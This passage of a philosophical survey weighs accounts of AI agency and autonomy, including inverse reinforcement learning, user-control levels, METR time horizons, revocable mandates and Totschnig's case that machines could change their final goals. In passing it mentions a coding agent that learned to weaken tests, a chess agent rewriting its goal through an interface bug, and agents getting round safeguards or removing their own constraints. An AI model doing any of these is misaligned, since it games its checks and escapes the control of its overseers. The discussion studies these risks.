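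R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + f(s) − γE[f(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability of response a in situation s, λ measures how random the system's choices are, γ is the discount factor, and E[f(s′)] is the average of f over the possible next situations. The function f can be almost anything. Suppose the thermostat turns the heating on 99 times out of 100 at 17°C. If λ = 1 and only the next step counts (γ = 0), the reward for "on" must be about 4.6 higher than the reward for "off", because log(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6. But we can't tell from the thermostat's behaviour how good or bad it is to be at 17°C. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to a much wider class of problems.

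Other researchers add other assumptions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows rewards to change over time but assumes that they rarely do. Abel and colleagues also mention Occam's razor, although the paper they cite for it, by Armstrong and Mindermann, is titled *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

Experiments can partly replace these assumptions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) showed that data from a second environment, or from an agent with a different discount rate, can determine the reward up to a constant. Swapping the heater for a cooler provides a second environment. A thermostat that pursued comfort would learn to switch the cooler on in a warm room. A real one never does, however long it runs, so comfort was not its goal, though it may have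 been its designers'. Abel and colleagues say only that behaviour leaves rewards open "without intervention", so this part of their case is strongest when observers don't intervene.

### Adapting to what?

The last of the four conditions is adaptivity. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the only useful question is what it adapts to. A thermostat, whose output changes with the temperature, is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule that connects readings to responses has to change.

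Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They don't define a reference frame mathematically or prove that agency depends on one, though they think the materials for doing both already exist. This gap matters because their four claims are only about "nearly all" systems, "many" systems, or the existence of some cases. All four could be true even if a gas were not an agent in any reasonable frame and a person were an agent in every one.

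The comparison with physics is also incomplete, because nobody has supplied a rule for converting a verdict about agency from one frame to another. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other. Without a similar rule for agency, it is hard to tell whether two frames describe the same facts differently or are used to answer different questions.

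### Agency as something people attribute

Some social scientists put more weight on how a community treats a system than on which variables one observer selects. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) regard agency as a status that people confer on one another, and sometimes on things, when dealing with them, rather than a property that an AI model has more or less of. Others have said the same of autonomy. They argue that its limits in machines shift with the social context, and that putting people and machines on the same level would be a normative choice rather than an inevitable result of technical progress.

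Timaite and Castelle draw on the linguistic anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide agency into *flexibility* and *accountability*. An agent is flexible if it can control its behaviour, design that behaviour to achieve something and anticipate how others will react. It is accountable if others praise or blame what it does, recognise its right to do it, or hold it to duties. Timaite and Castelle examined six influential computer science definitions of agents from 1993 to 1997. All six included control and design, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any form of accountability, such as an expectation that an agent will return a favour.

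Timaite and Castelle's test is whether people would blame an AI agent, demand that it answer for what it did, or give it a present and expect one in return. They think this still sounds absurd, and conclude that AI "agents" have little agency despite all the talk about them. An AI's status as an agent can change, however. California has both granted and revoked permission for driverless cars to operate, which they interpret as giving and withdrawing a limited form of agency.

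Timaite and Castelle are right that people's willingness to hold something accountable is a social fact that can't be found in a network's weights. But if attribution were all there is to agency, a community could never be mistaken about it, and they evidently think it can be. They compare researchers who look for deception in language models to the witch-doctors of the Azande, a people of central Africa, who used divination to find the hidden intention behind a misfortune. This comparison is a criticism only if the researchers attribute intentions that the models lack, which depends on facts about the models as well as the researchers. Attribution also has no direct effect on what a machine does. A coding agent that has learned to weaken tests will keep doing so even if everyone in the office regards it as a tool.

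### Are people agents only relative to a frame?

If agency always depends on a frame, then whether human beings are agents depends on one too. A physiologist can describe a woman crossing the road as a series of muscle contractions and never mention where she is going. Many people would reject the theory for this reason, since we are surer that people act than that agency is relative. Choosing a frame also seems to be an action, so the observer's own agency would depend on a further frame. Two people could avoid an infinite regress of observers if each counted as an agent in a frame the other had chosen, but it is odd to suppose that either has to wait for the other's description before she can choose anything.

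The usual reply is that some frames are better than others. Dennett imagined a Martian who could calculate the movements of every particle on Earth but knew nothing of beliefs and desires. If an Earthling hears a woman promise to bring wine to dinner, he can predict that she will arrive with a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by tracking a vast number of physical events, and the Earthling's success would look "marvelous and inexplicable" to him, according to a passage reproduced in *The intentional stance*. Calling a person an agent lets the Earthling make predictions he could not otherwise make, whereas calling a rock an agent does not help anyone predict what it will do.

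Abel and colleagues leave the details to later research, but suggest that observers might choose frames for their power to predict or explain. This would rule out silly cases such as *Zero*, which fits every thermostat and so predicts nothing about any of them. But agency would then depend partly on a fact about the system, because an observer doesn't decide whether a description succeeds, even though she decides which predictions she wants and her abilities limit what she can calculate.

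Philosophers dispute how far such descriptions state facts about the system. Dennett later called beliefs and desires "real patterns", but Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far that commits him to realism. Millhouse proposes a firmer criterion: a physical system clearly has a pattern if a short program can translate the system's states into that pattern. For example, someone could read a game of chess into the splashes of a waterfall, but the program would have to list the splashes one by one, so it would not be short.

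*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) opposes any return to realism. It argues that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a model fits a system, and that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. For example, a mouse in a maze may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. If the maze contains no cheese, no route is better than another for finding it, so a mouse that wanders at random is behaving optimally.

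They also looked for goals inside machines. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another program to identify a network's task from its weights. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that the networks contained no goals, because anyone could have told them apart by giving them a few examples to classify.

The point about the mouse is better, since no finite set of observations will settle exactly how specific the mouse's goal is. But experimenters can narrow down the possibilities by offering it bread instead of cheese, or by feeding it beforehand. Fit is a relation between a model and a system, but an observer can't make a model fit by deciding that it does, any more than someone can make a key fit a lock that way.

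Predicting behaviour is less helpful for identifying self-determination. One student may have chosen medicine after long thought, while another's parents chose it for her and she never questioned it. Both revise for the same exams, and assuming that each wants to be a doctor predicts their behaviour equally well. To tell them apart, an observer would have to see how each responds to a good reason to stop studying medicine.

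## The case that machine autonomy is a matter of who keeps control

People who use a machine often care less about whether it could give up its goal than about whether they could make it do so. Some writers define autonomy to reflect this concern, as a relation between the machine and people that depends on how much control people give the machine and whether they can take that control back.

### Leaving the driving to a car

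Wheeler argues that self-governance in a machine means control over its own activity. He mentions the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. Something can control itself without controlling everything that affects it. Following Dennett, Wheeler gives the example of a footballer who can't control the wind but still controls his free kick, and scores by allowing for the wind or even exploiting it.

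Wheeler thinks that present machines fall well short of full autonomy, but he also recognises a milder kind, which a system has when people cede it significant control over a task. His main example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software detected her six seconds before the impact and classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle (she was pushing one). With about a second left, it determined that the car needed to brake hard, but it had no emergency braking system to use, because Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car behave erratically. They had also switched off the manufacturer's emergency brakes so that these would not conflict with Uber's software.

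Wheeler argues that such cases pose a dilemma. If a car has to consult a person before it classifies or acts, it isn't autonomous in any reasonable sense, and there is little point in building it. If it doesn't have to, people bear the risks. But the crash suggests that control can be assigned separately for each task. Uber had left steering and recognition to the software and emergency braking to the safety driver.

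The case also fits the argument of Mindell's *Our Robots, Ourselves* that "autonomous" robots depend on people at every stage. Mindell holds that a robot working alone is still carrying out plans that people built into it, so we should ask which people are involved, where and when. In Tempe, engineers had decided beforehand how the software could use the brakes, a driver sat in the car, and the company suspended its road tests afterwards. These facts are a good reason not to describe the car as acting alone, but they don't show that people were in control throughout, because the engineers who had shaped the car's behaviour couldn't change it in the last second.

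### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* presents a scale of how much people leave to a machine, based on the user's role. In its example, one agent handles a single request for research on the use of generative AI in the United States, with the same model and tools at every level.

1. *Operator.* The user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and proposes completions for her code.
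2. *Collaborator.* The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. They divide the tasks between them, and she can take over the agent's share whenever she likes.
3. *Consultant.* The agent plans and does the work, asking the user for her preferences and expertise. She can comment, pause it and request changes, but she may have no way of taking over.
4. *Approver.* The user's part shrinks to approving or refusing what the agent puts to her.
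5. *Observer.* The user watches.

Because only the user's role changes, the essay concludes that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. It also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. One with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

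Developers do decide how much autonomy to give an agent, and they can run the same model under very different rules. But autonomy depends more on capability than the essay suggests. At the consultant level, the agent must decide when to consult the user, and the essay lists how to do this as an open question. An agent that is bad at recognising when it needs advice will ask too rarely, so it will have more autonomy in practice than its developers intended.

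The essay also allows the user to be another AI agent. If a medical agent had a chatbot as its operator and consulted it about every step, the medical agent would have very little autonomy on this scale, even if no human was following the conversation. The scale therefore measures how closely someone or something supervises an agent, and a low level of autonomy does not guarantee human control.

### Task length and permission

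The best-known measure of what AI agents can do by themselves comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt software tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

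In May 2026, METR added an early version of the model Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Six months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

METR (2026) describes a model's time horizon as the amount of human labour that the model can replace with a 50 per cent success rate. This is different from the length of time the model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The estimates are also imprecise. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Success rates also vary among tasks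 of similar length. A GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

Even a perfect measure of task length would not show what a model is allowed to do. A company can let a coding agent prepare a repair that would take an engineer three days but forbid it to install the repair without approval. A thermostat may run for years without anyone checking it, although it could not complete any of METR's tasks.

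Longer tasks make permission harder to manage. If an agent does three days' worth of an engineer's work between requests for approval, the person who approves it has to judge it all at once, perhaps in a few minutes. She still has the authority to refuse, but she is less likely to know when she should.

### Who can call back the goal?

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, published in September 2026, defines autonomy solely in terms of authority. It defines a *mandate* as a record of what an agent may do on behalf of a person, the principal, who creates the record and can revoke it. It calls an agent *delegated* if it has a mandate and *autonomous* if it does not. An autonomous agent may have generated its own goals, received them when someone built it, or taken them over from a person who then gave up all authority over them.

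An agent that assigns work to another can pass on only as much authority as it has. If a user allows her agent to spend £100, the agent cannot authorise a second agent to spend £200. This limit helps with the case of the medical agent whose only user is a chatbot, because one can trace the medical agent's authority through the chatbot to whoever gave the chatbot its task.

Revoking an agent's mandate ends its authority to act for someone, whereas shutting it down ends its operation. A software vendor may be able to shut an agent down while its customer controls the mandate. On this definition, an agent can therefore be autonomous even though its owner can turn it off at any moment. That is a strange result if autonomy is supposed to be about control, because most people would regard the power to shut an agent down as a large part of keeping control. The paper calls for every agent to have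 an identifiable owner with that power.

Someone can also control an agent without having authority over it. Suppose an assistant reads an email demanding an urgent bank transfer. The paper does not count the email as an instruction, however it is worded, because the sender has no authority over the assistant, which should treat it only as evidence of a probable scam. If the assistant pays anyway, the fraudster has controlled what it did, but it is still the user's delegate. Predicting the assistant's behaviour therefore requires knowing who controls it, but what it was entitled to do depends on its mandate.

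The following table compares examples by where the goal comes from and whether anyone retains authority over it, and lists the senses in which each example is autonomous. Hood's definition in *The Autonomy Threshold* requires both that the standard of success be self-generated and that no one have the authority to override it.

| | Someone can revoke or override the goal | Nobody can revoke or override the goal |
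|---|---|---|
| People supplied the goal | A coding agent repairs a company's tax function. *Autonomous as:* operationally independent | A robot goes on collecting plastic from a harbour after its makers have given up all authority over it. *Autonomous as:* operationally independent; free of retained authority |
| The machine chose the goal | An imagined research machine takes up a project of its own, but its laboratory can still replace the project. *Autonomous as:* operationally independent; self-determining | The same machine continues after the laboratory has given up that authority. *Autonomous as:* operationally independent; self-determining; free of retained authority; autonomous in Hood's sense |

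The CoinRun agents, which ran past the coin to the end of the level, have no obvious place in this table, because nobody meant them to have the goal of reaching the end and they didn't choose it either. Those who define autonomy by who keeps authority can ignore this difficulty. They only need to know whether the researchers kept the authority to correct the agents, which is usually easier to find out than where a goal came from.

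Deciding who keeps control is not always easy, though. The paper's example of an autonomous agent is a program that learns a game by playing against itself. Its trainers choose winning as its goal, and they could normally retrain it to pursue a different one. If that counts as authority to override its goal, the program is not autonomous. One could reply that the trainers merely own the program and have never asked it to act on their behalf. But the power to retrain is more than an off switch, since it lets them replace the goal and leave the program running.

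### The argument against full autonomy

If machine autonomy is a matter of how much control people give up, people can choose to keep that control. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that people should stop short of the highest level of autonomy. Their scale is based on who controls each part of a program. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between branches of the program, selects tools and their inputs, and determines whether to continue and with which step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

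Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about the benefits and harms of agents from product descriptions, industry surveys, news articles and research. They sorted these under 14 values and considered how each value is affected as people give up more control. They expect both benefits and risks to grow for some values, such as efficiency, but conclude that the risks grow for privacy, safety and security.

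Their reasoning is clearest for security. Up to the fourth level, developers control which code an agent can use and can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code may open a route that no developer foresaw. Their argument about safety is that steps that are harmless individually may be harmful in combination, and that an agent might devise a way around a safeguard. They also recall a 1980 incident in which computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error.

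Some researchers reply that fully autonomous systems could help us understand human intelligence, or that artificial general intelligence would have to be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over a general intelligence. They also doubt that artificial agents have mental states, so they see no value in the machines' own agency that could offset the risks.

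The case is strong where a mistake would be catastrophic and a person has time to catch it, as in 1980. The general claim that "the more control people cede, the greater the risk" has weaker support. It rests on the judgement of Mitchell and colleagues about each value, not on measured rates of harm, and the Uber crash is a partial exception. The car's software determined that braking was necessary but could not apply the emergency brakes. Giving it control of them might have saved the pedestrian, although it might also have caused other accidents.

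It is also unclear which agents they oppose. They describe a fully autonomous agent as one that writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", but their scale puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top, even if a user asked it to. Coding agents now do this every day while their users remain free to stop them. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* would class these agents as delegated. The argument applies much better to agents whose code could remove their constraints, because people might then keep formal authority over them but lose the means to exercise it.

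### Who benefits from talk of artificial agency?

In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, a 2026 talk, Bryson argues that treating AI products as self-governing, or as our peers, misleads people about who is in control. She does not object to the word "agent" alone, which she uses for anything that brings about change, including a chemical agent.

She compares machine autonomy with the autonomy of nations. A nation is autonomous to the extent that it controls what happens within its borders, and no nation is completely autonomous, because others affect its costs and its access to resources. An AI "friend", she says, consists of a large model derived from human culture, "guardrails" that developers designed and trained, and a memory of one user. She imagines this arrangement multiplied by two billion and describes the result as "by no means autonomous". Users are dealing with a company's output,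 though each may feel they have met an individual.

Bryson thinks that companies exploit our tendency to see machines as people, and that AI often blurs accountability, though it need not. Schlienger (2025) similarly objects in *The Fallacy of Autonomous AI* that declaring machines autonomous "disguises the human agency" behind them. Schlienger sees computer code as a form of writing, and the machines that run it as extensions of human thought.

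The comparison with nations supports a weaker conclusion than Bryson's. If autonomy is a continuum and even sovereign states depend on one another, then a machine that depends on a company can still have some autonomy. Her political point still holds, because a company that can change the guardrails for every user at once has kept control of what matters most. But denying that a machine is autonomous can also mislead people. Someone who hears that an agent is "only a tool" may assume that a person is watching it, when at the observer level it may do a great deal before anyone reacts. It is more informative to say who can change the agent's goal and whether anyone is in a position to notice that it needs changing.

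### The abandoned robot and the soldier

The harbour robot is a somewhat difficult case for the definition of autonomy as freedom from retained authority. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* first requires that the robot be an agent, meaning that it perceives its situation, holds standing commitments, appraises what matters at the moment, selects its behaviour within constraints, and revises what it does in response to results. A wind-up toy does not meet these conditions, so abandoning it does not make it autonomous. If the robot does meet them, it was a delegated agent while its makers could still redirect it, and it became an autonomous one when they gave up that authority, even though its hardware, software and behaviour stayed the same.

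A defender can reply that many real changes are like this. A colony becomes autonomous when the ruling power signs a treaty, even if nothing visible changes there. The change in the robot's status also has practical consequences. If it starts to collect fishing nets because they are made of plastic, no one has the authority to give it a different goal, and people can at most disable it. But a newly autonomous colony can pass laws it could not pass before, whereas the robot can do nothing new and is no more able than before to consider whether collecting plastic is worthwhile.

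The same definition has the opposite problem when applied to people. A soldier ordered to hold a bridge is acting on someone else's behalf, under an authorisation her commander can revoke, so she counts as delegated rather than autonomous. Yet she may have considered the order and decided it was right, and she could refuse it if she decided otherwise.

One could answer that she is a delegate only in her role as a soldier, and is autonomous when she goes on leave. This works for most people who take orders, but not for enslaved people, whose owners claimed authority over everything they did. Enslaved people still had purposes of their own, which is partly why the claim wronged them. We can therefore judge from retained authority whether someone is free from another's rule, but not whether she has ends of her own.

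The difference shows when someone uses the authority. A soldier whose commander calls her back may still believe the bridge was worth defending, or she may be glad to go home and see her daughter. If a user cancels the repair of the tax function, the coding agent normally has nothing else it was trying to do.

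## The case that a machine could come to choose its own ends

The research machine that takes up a project of its own is imaginary, and an influential argument implies that no well-designed machine would do this. Totschnig calls this the *finality argument* and finds it in the work of most writers on the long-term risks of AI, but he thinks it fails. If he is right, a machine could start with a goal that people gave it and later replace it with one it chose.

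### Why a rational machine would keep its goal

The finality argument assumes that a rational agent has a well-defined final goal, because otherwise it would have no basis for preferring one action to another. The agent judges every possible action by that goal. Changing the goal is one of those actions, so the agent must judge the change by how well it would serve the current goal.

Suppose a machine wants to make as many paper clips as possible, and could rewrite itself to want drawing pins instead. If it keeps its goal, it will make 100 paper clips. If it changes the goal, it will finish the 5 clips it has already started and then make 200 drawing pins. The machine making the choice wants paper clips, so it would prefer to keep its goal and make 100 clips rather than 5, although a machine that wanted drawing pins would prefer the change. As *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation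 of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) points out with a similar example, the machine needs a criterion for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is its present goal.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put this argument into mathematical form and found that it holds only for some agents. They call an agent *realistic* if it foresees how a new goal would change its behaviour and scores that future by its present goal. A *hedonistic* agent scores each outcome by whatever goal it will have by then. In slightly simplified notation, they value an action at time t as follows:

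- Realistic: E[u<sub>t</sub>(h<sub>t</sub>) + γu<sub>t</sub>(h<sub>t+1</sub>) + γ²u<sub>t</sub>(h<sub>t+2</sub>) + …]
- Hedonistic: E[u<sub>t+1</sub>(h<sub>t</sub>) + γu<sub>t+2</sub>(h<sub>t+1</sub>) + γ²u<sub>t+3</sub>(h<sub>t+2</sub>) + …]

Here h is everything that has happened up to a given step, u is the goal that scores it, γ is the discount factor and E means the expected value. The realistic agent uses the same u throughout, while the hedonistic agent's u changes whenever it rewrites its goal. An *ignorant* agent also scores by its present goal, but it predicts the future as if rewriting itself would make no difference to what it does. Without discounting, the three would score the paper-clip choice like this:

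| Agent | Keep the goal | Switch to drawing pins | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 100 | 5 | Keeps its goal |
| Hedonistic | 100 | 200 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | May do either |

Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its goal with one that gives every outcome full marks. A hedonistic agent would use the bug because any outcome would then satisfy its goal. A realistic agent would leave its goal alone because it would foresee winning fewer games after the change.

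So some machines would change their final goals, but not in a way that resembles self-determination. The hedonistic agent picks whichever goal is easiest to satisfy, and the ignorant agent may lose its goal by accident.

Bostrom (2012) acknowledges in *The Superintelligent Will* that even a realistic agent sometimes has reason to change its goal. For example, a supplier might sell extra wire only to a machine that values keeping its promises for its own sake. If the wire would raise output from 100 clips to 150, the machine has reason to make keeping its promises a second final goal. It might also save storage by deleting a part of its goal that it rarely needs. In both cases, the old goal justifies the change.

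In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) make the more radical objection that it is never instrumentally irrational to abandon a goal. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. A machine that has given up the goal of making paper clips no longer has that goal, so there is no time at which it has the goal and fails to pursue it.

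This is more convincing for goals that lapse than for goals an agent deliberately discards. A runner who loses interest in a marathon hasn't failed to do anything she should have done. But if she still wants to run it and takes a pill she knows will remove the desire, she seems to be acting against her own aim. Even if abandoning a goal is permissible, the realistic agent has no motive to abandon its goal while it is comparing 100 with 5.

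### Learning what the goal means

Totschnig objects that the finality argument treats an agent's goal as separate from its beliefs about the world. An agent understands its goal in terms of those beliefs, so learning more may change how it understands the goal.

He takes an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen. A superintelligent machine that wants to maximise the number of paper clips could turn all the paper, and everyone who uses it, into small bent pieces of wire. But with nothing left to clip and nobody to clip it, these pieces of wire might no longer count as paper clips. If the machine decides that they wouldn't, it has reason to stop long before it has used up the world.

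Petersen suggests that a designer could avoid the question by specifying only an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes. Totschnig doubts that any specification is completely unambiguous, because technical terms depend on scientific theories. The official definition of the metre, for instance, has relied on the speed of light in a vacuum since 1983. If a theory turns out to be wrong, the machine may face the difficulty we would have with an old instruction to collect phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. It could conclude that the task is impossible, or try to work out what its designers would have wanted if they had known the theory was wrong.

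Totschnig concludes that when a machine reinterprets its goal in this way, we should regard it "for all practical purposes" as determining the goal for itself. This conclusion seems hasty. A doctor who set out in 1870 to cure consumption, and learned in 1882 that a bacterium causes it, might have changed almost everything about her research. But she would still have had the same goal, and would only have learned more about it. Similarly, Bostrom says that an agent whose basic concepts change may have to translate its old goal into the new concepts.

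Other reinterpretations are drift that nobody chooses, including the machine. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) shows that when an agent is imperfect at choosing the best action, repeatedly modifying itself can make its goals diverge exponentially from the original ones. If each modification preserved 95 per cent of the match, 20 modifications would leave only about 36 per cent. The paper finds no such decay when the agent's only defect is inaccurate knowledge. This does not count against Totschnig, because the model leaves out the effect he has in mind. It scores histories with a mathematical function whose meaning never depends on the agent's concepts.

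Totschnig relies heavily on the fact that we can't predict how a machine with a very strange worldview would understand our words. That is a good reason not to count on controlling the machine, but it isn't evidence of self-determination, since we can't predict next month's weather either. A better candidate for self-determination would be a machine that saw two reasonable readings of "paper clip" and adopted one because it judged that useless clips were not worth making. If the machine adopted that reading because its makers would have preferred it, it would still be serving them.

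### Must an intelligent machine ask what justifies its goal?

That example already depends on the machine caring about what is worth doing, which is the subject of Totschnig's other reply. He thinks a general intelligence would understand goals in general as well as its own. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it, so it would adopt only goals it considered valid. He calls this argument "incontrovertible".

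The goals a machine would adopt depend on where values come from, which philosophers have not settled. Totschnig considers four possible sources: the objective world, the agent's own reason, its evolution and its subjective will. He expects the machine to change its original goal on all four views. This is hardest to see if the source is subjective will, because a machine that decided that value comes from what it wants, and noticed that it wants paper clips, would apparently have all the justification it needed to keep that goal.

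Understanding a standard also doesn't guarantee caring about it. An anthropologist can learn which foods a religion forbids, and explain the rules better than most believers, without feeling any obligation to follow them. A machine might similarly understand what people count as a good reason for a goal, agree that making paper clips fails the test, and go on making them. Totschnig also assumes that every goal needs support from something higher, whereas defenders of the finality argument say that nothing ranks above a final goal. The justification never ends unless some value needs no support, and we would then need to know why the number of paper clips can't be that value.

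Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is the best-known statement of the opposing view. According to the thesis, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine could have a great deal of this skill and no final goal except to count the grains of sand on an island.

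Bostrom finds some support in David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire. But he adds that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A machine might have desires strong enough to outweigh any motive its beliefs gave it, or it might be highly intelligent without acquiring the motivating beliefs. He says that even if some moral facts move everyone who fully understands them, a machine could plan perfectly and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

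Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute that, but points out that the man could still be extremely good at arranging for his pains to fall on Tuesdays.

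Some philosophers reply that this idea of intelligence is too thin. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, hold that a machine pursuing pointless ends by sophisticated means "isn't really an intelligent machine". They want designers to build machines that reason about which ends are good, though they don't ask for autonomy in Kant's sense. This is a reasonable aim for research, but the paper-clip machine would be just as able to get wire whether or not we called it intelligent.

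Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who warn of human extinction from AI use "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI will escape our control requires *general* intelligence, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, which only finds means to given ends. This distinction would help Totschnig if a machine had to be able to question its goals before it could outwit us. It probably does have to be able to think about them, if only to anticipate that people will try to change them, but it could do that without asking whether the goals are good.

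So Totschnig hasn't shown that a general intelligence must seek a justification for its goal, but he doesn't need to, because his thesis is only that a machine *could* come to choose its ends. Bostrom's claim is also about what is possible, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against treating it as a claim about which goals are likely. If almost any final goal can be combined with high intelligence, then so can the goal of doing whatever there is most reason to do. Bostrom allows that an agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. A machine with such a goal could take up a project, hear a good argument against it and give it up.

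A defender of the finality argument will answer that such a machine never changes its *final* goal, which was always to follow the best reasons. That may be true, but a person who keeps asking what is worth doing has the same constant aim, and we don't usually consider her less autonomous for it. The orthogonality thesis therefore allows for a machine that determines its own ends, but it rules out any guarantee that a sufficiently intelligent machine will do so. Totschnig's conclusion that fear of a paper-clip machine is "unfounded" requires that guarantee, so it goes beyond what he has shown.

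### What general models change

In his 2020 article, Totschnig accepted that the systems that existed then seemed to confirm the finality argument, but he said this was because each was confined to one domain. A self-driving car, for example, could learn only about road traffic, so it could never discover anything that might make it doubt the value of driving someone to work.

That explanation no longer covers the leading systems. Today's language models can discuss almost any subject, including moral philosophy, how developers train models and what a model's goals ought to be, so they can formulate the question of whether a goal is justified. Their networks normally stay fixed during use, much like the world models Totschnig described, but an agent can learn a lot during a task and keep a record of it. For example, if a coding agent discovers that one city levies two sales taxes, it can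 conclude that some of the double charges it was asked to remove are correct. The agent has then reinterpreted its goal, although it is still trying to do what the user wants.

General models also fit the finality argument badly for a reason Totschnig did not discuss. Its defenders have to explain why people sometimes change their deepest aims, as when a political campaigner gives up her cause to devote herself to her family. According to Totschnig, they reply that evolution left people with a jumble of instincts and social influences instead of one well-defined final goal, whereas engineers can program machines properly. But nobody writes a final goal into a language model. Its tendencies come from an enormous variety of human writing and several kinds of further training, so by the defenders' own standard it resembles the campaigner more than the paper-clip machine.

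So the finality argument gives us little reason to expect that the goals of such a model will stay fixed. That doesn't mean the model will choose new ones, because a jumble of tendencies can also shift without deliberation. Whether current models have stable goals, and where those goals come from, are empirical questions.

### Proposals for building one

Several authors have gone further and described what a self-governing machine would be like, though some explain far more than others.

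The computer scientist Richard Evans proposes the most definite mechanism. He restates Kant's theory of the mind in computational form and treats Kant's self-legislating agent as a specification for a machine that reprograms itself. His program, the Apperception Engine, receives a sequence of observations and searches for rules that explain them and combine them into a single coherent picture. If two lights always alternate, for example, it may construct the rule that each goes off when the other comes on. It then uses its own rules to interpret what it observes. Compston (2024), reviewing a collection that includes Evans's work, describes him as claiming that Kant's metaphysics could supply the architecture for an AI that is, in some essential respects, a person.

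The program writes its own rules, but they cover how things behave, not what to aim at. Kant thought reason makes both kinds of rules. A machine can predict when the lights will change without having any view on whether they should, and the programmer chose the standard it uses to choose between sets of rules. It therefore remains a hope that a machine able to make sense of experience could also come to choose its ends. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* proposes a "Self Modification Function" that would revise a machine's goals and values, but it specifies what the function should achieve without building it.

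Haidemariam (2026), in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, offers an equation for how goals change. "Synthetic teleology" is Haidemariam's term for an engineered capacity to pursue goals and revise them through self-evaluation:

G<sub>t+1</sub> = f(G<sub>t</sub>, S<sub>t</sub>, Δ<sub>t</sub>, E<sub>t</sub>)

The system's next goal depends on its present goal G, the situation S, the discrepancy Δ between what it sought and what it found, and a set of constraints E, such as safety rules and deadlines. In the main example, an agent sets out to write a survey of agentic AI in finance. It searches the databases, finds few relevant papers and detects a large discrepancy, so it changes its goal to a general survey of agentic AI with a subsection on finance.

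Engineers could build this with existing language models, using one call to the model to criticise progress and another to edit the goal. It is less clear that the agent would have a purpose of its own. The broader survey is a second-best way of giving somebody a survey, and Bostrom would call this a change of subgoal, which every intelligent agent makes routinely. Even a thermostat satisfies the equation if it lowers its target from 20°C to 18°C whenever the heater can't keep up, with f as the rule that its manufacturer installed. Haidemariam proposes ways to measure purposiveness, such as whether changes of goal follow the evidence, but reports no results from them. At one point Haidemariam says only that such systems operate "as if they possessed intrinsic goals", which is much weaker than claiming that they choose their purposes.

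In an essay for Aeon, the philosopher Peter Wolfendale asks whether we could build "artificial souls". He defines autonomy as the capacity to question our motivations. He argues that it can't mean choosing all of them at once, because we would then have no reasons for choosing. It also can't mean deriving them all from one overriding priority, such as survival or pleasure, because nature or upbringing would have fixed that priority for us. In his view, autonomous beings have many projects, preferences and principles, and when these conflict, they revise them by asking who they want to be.

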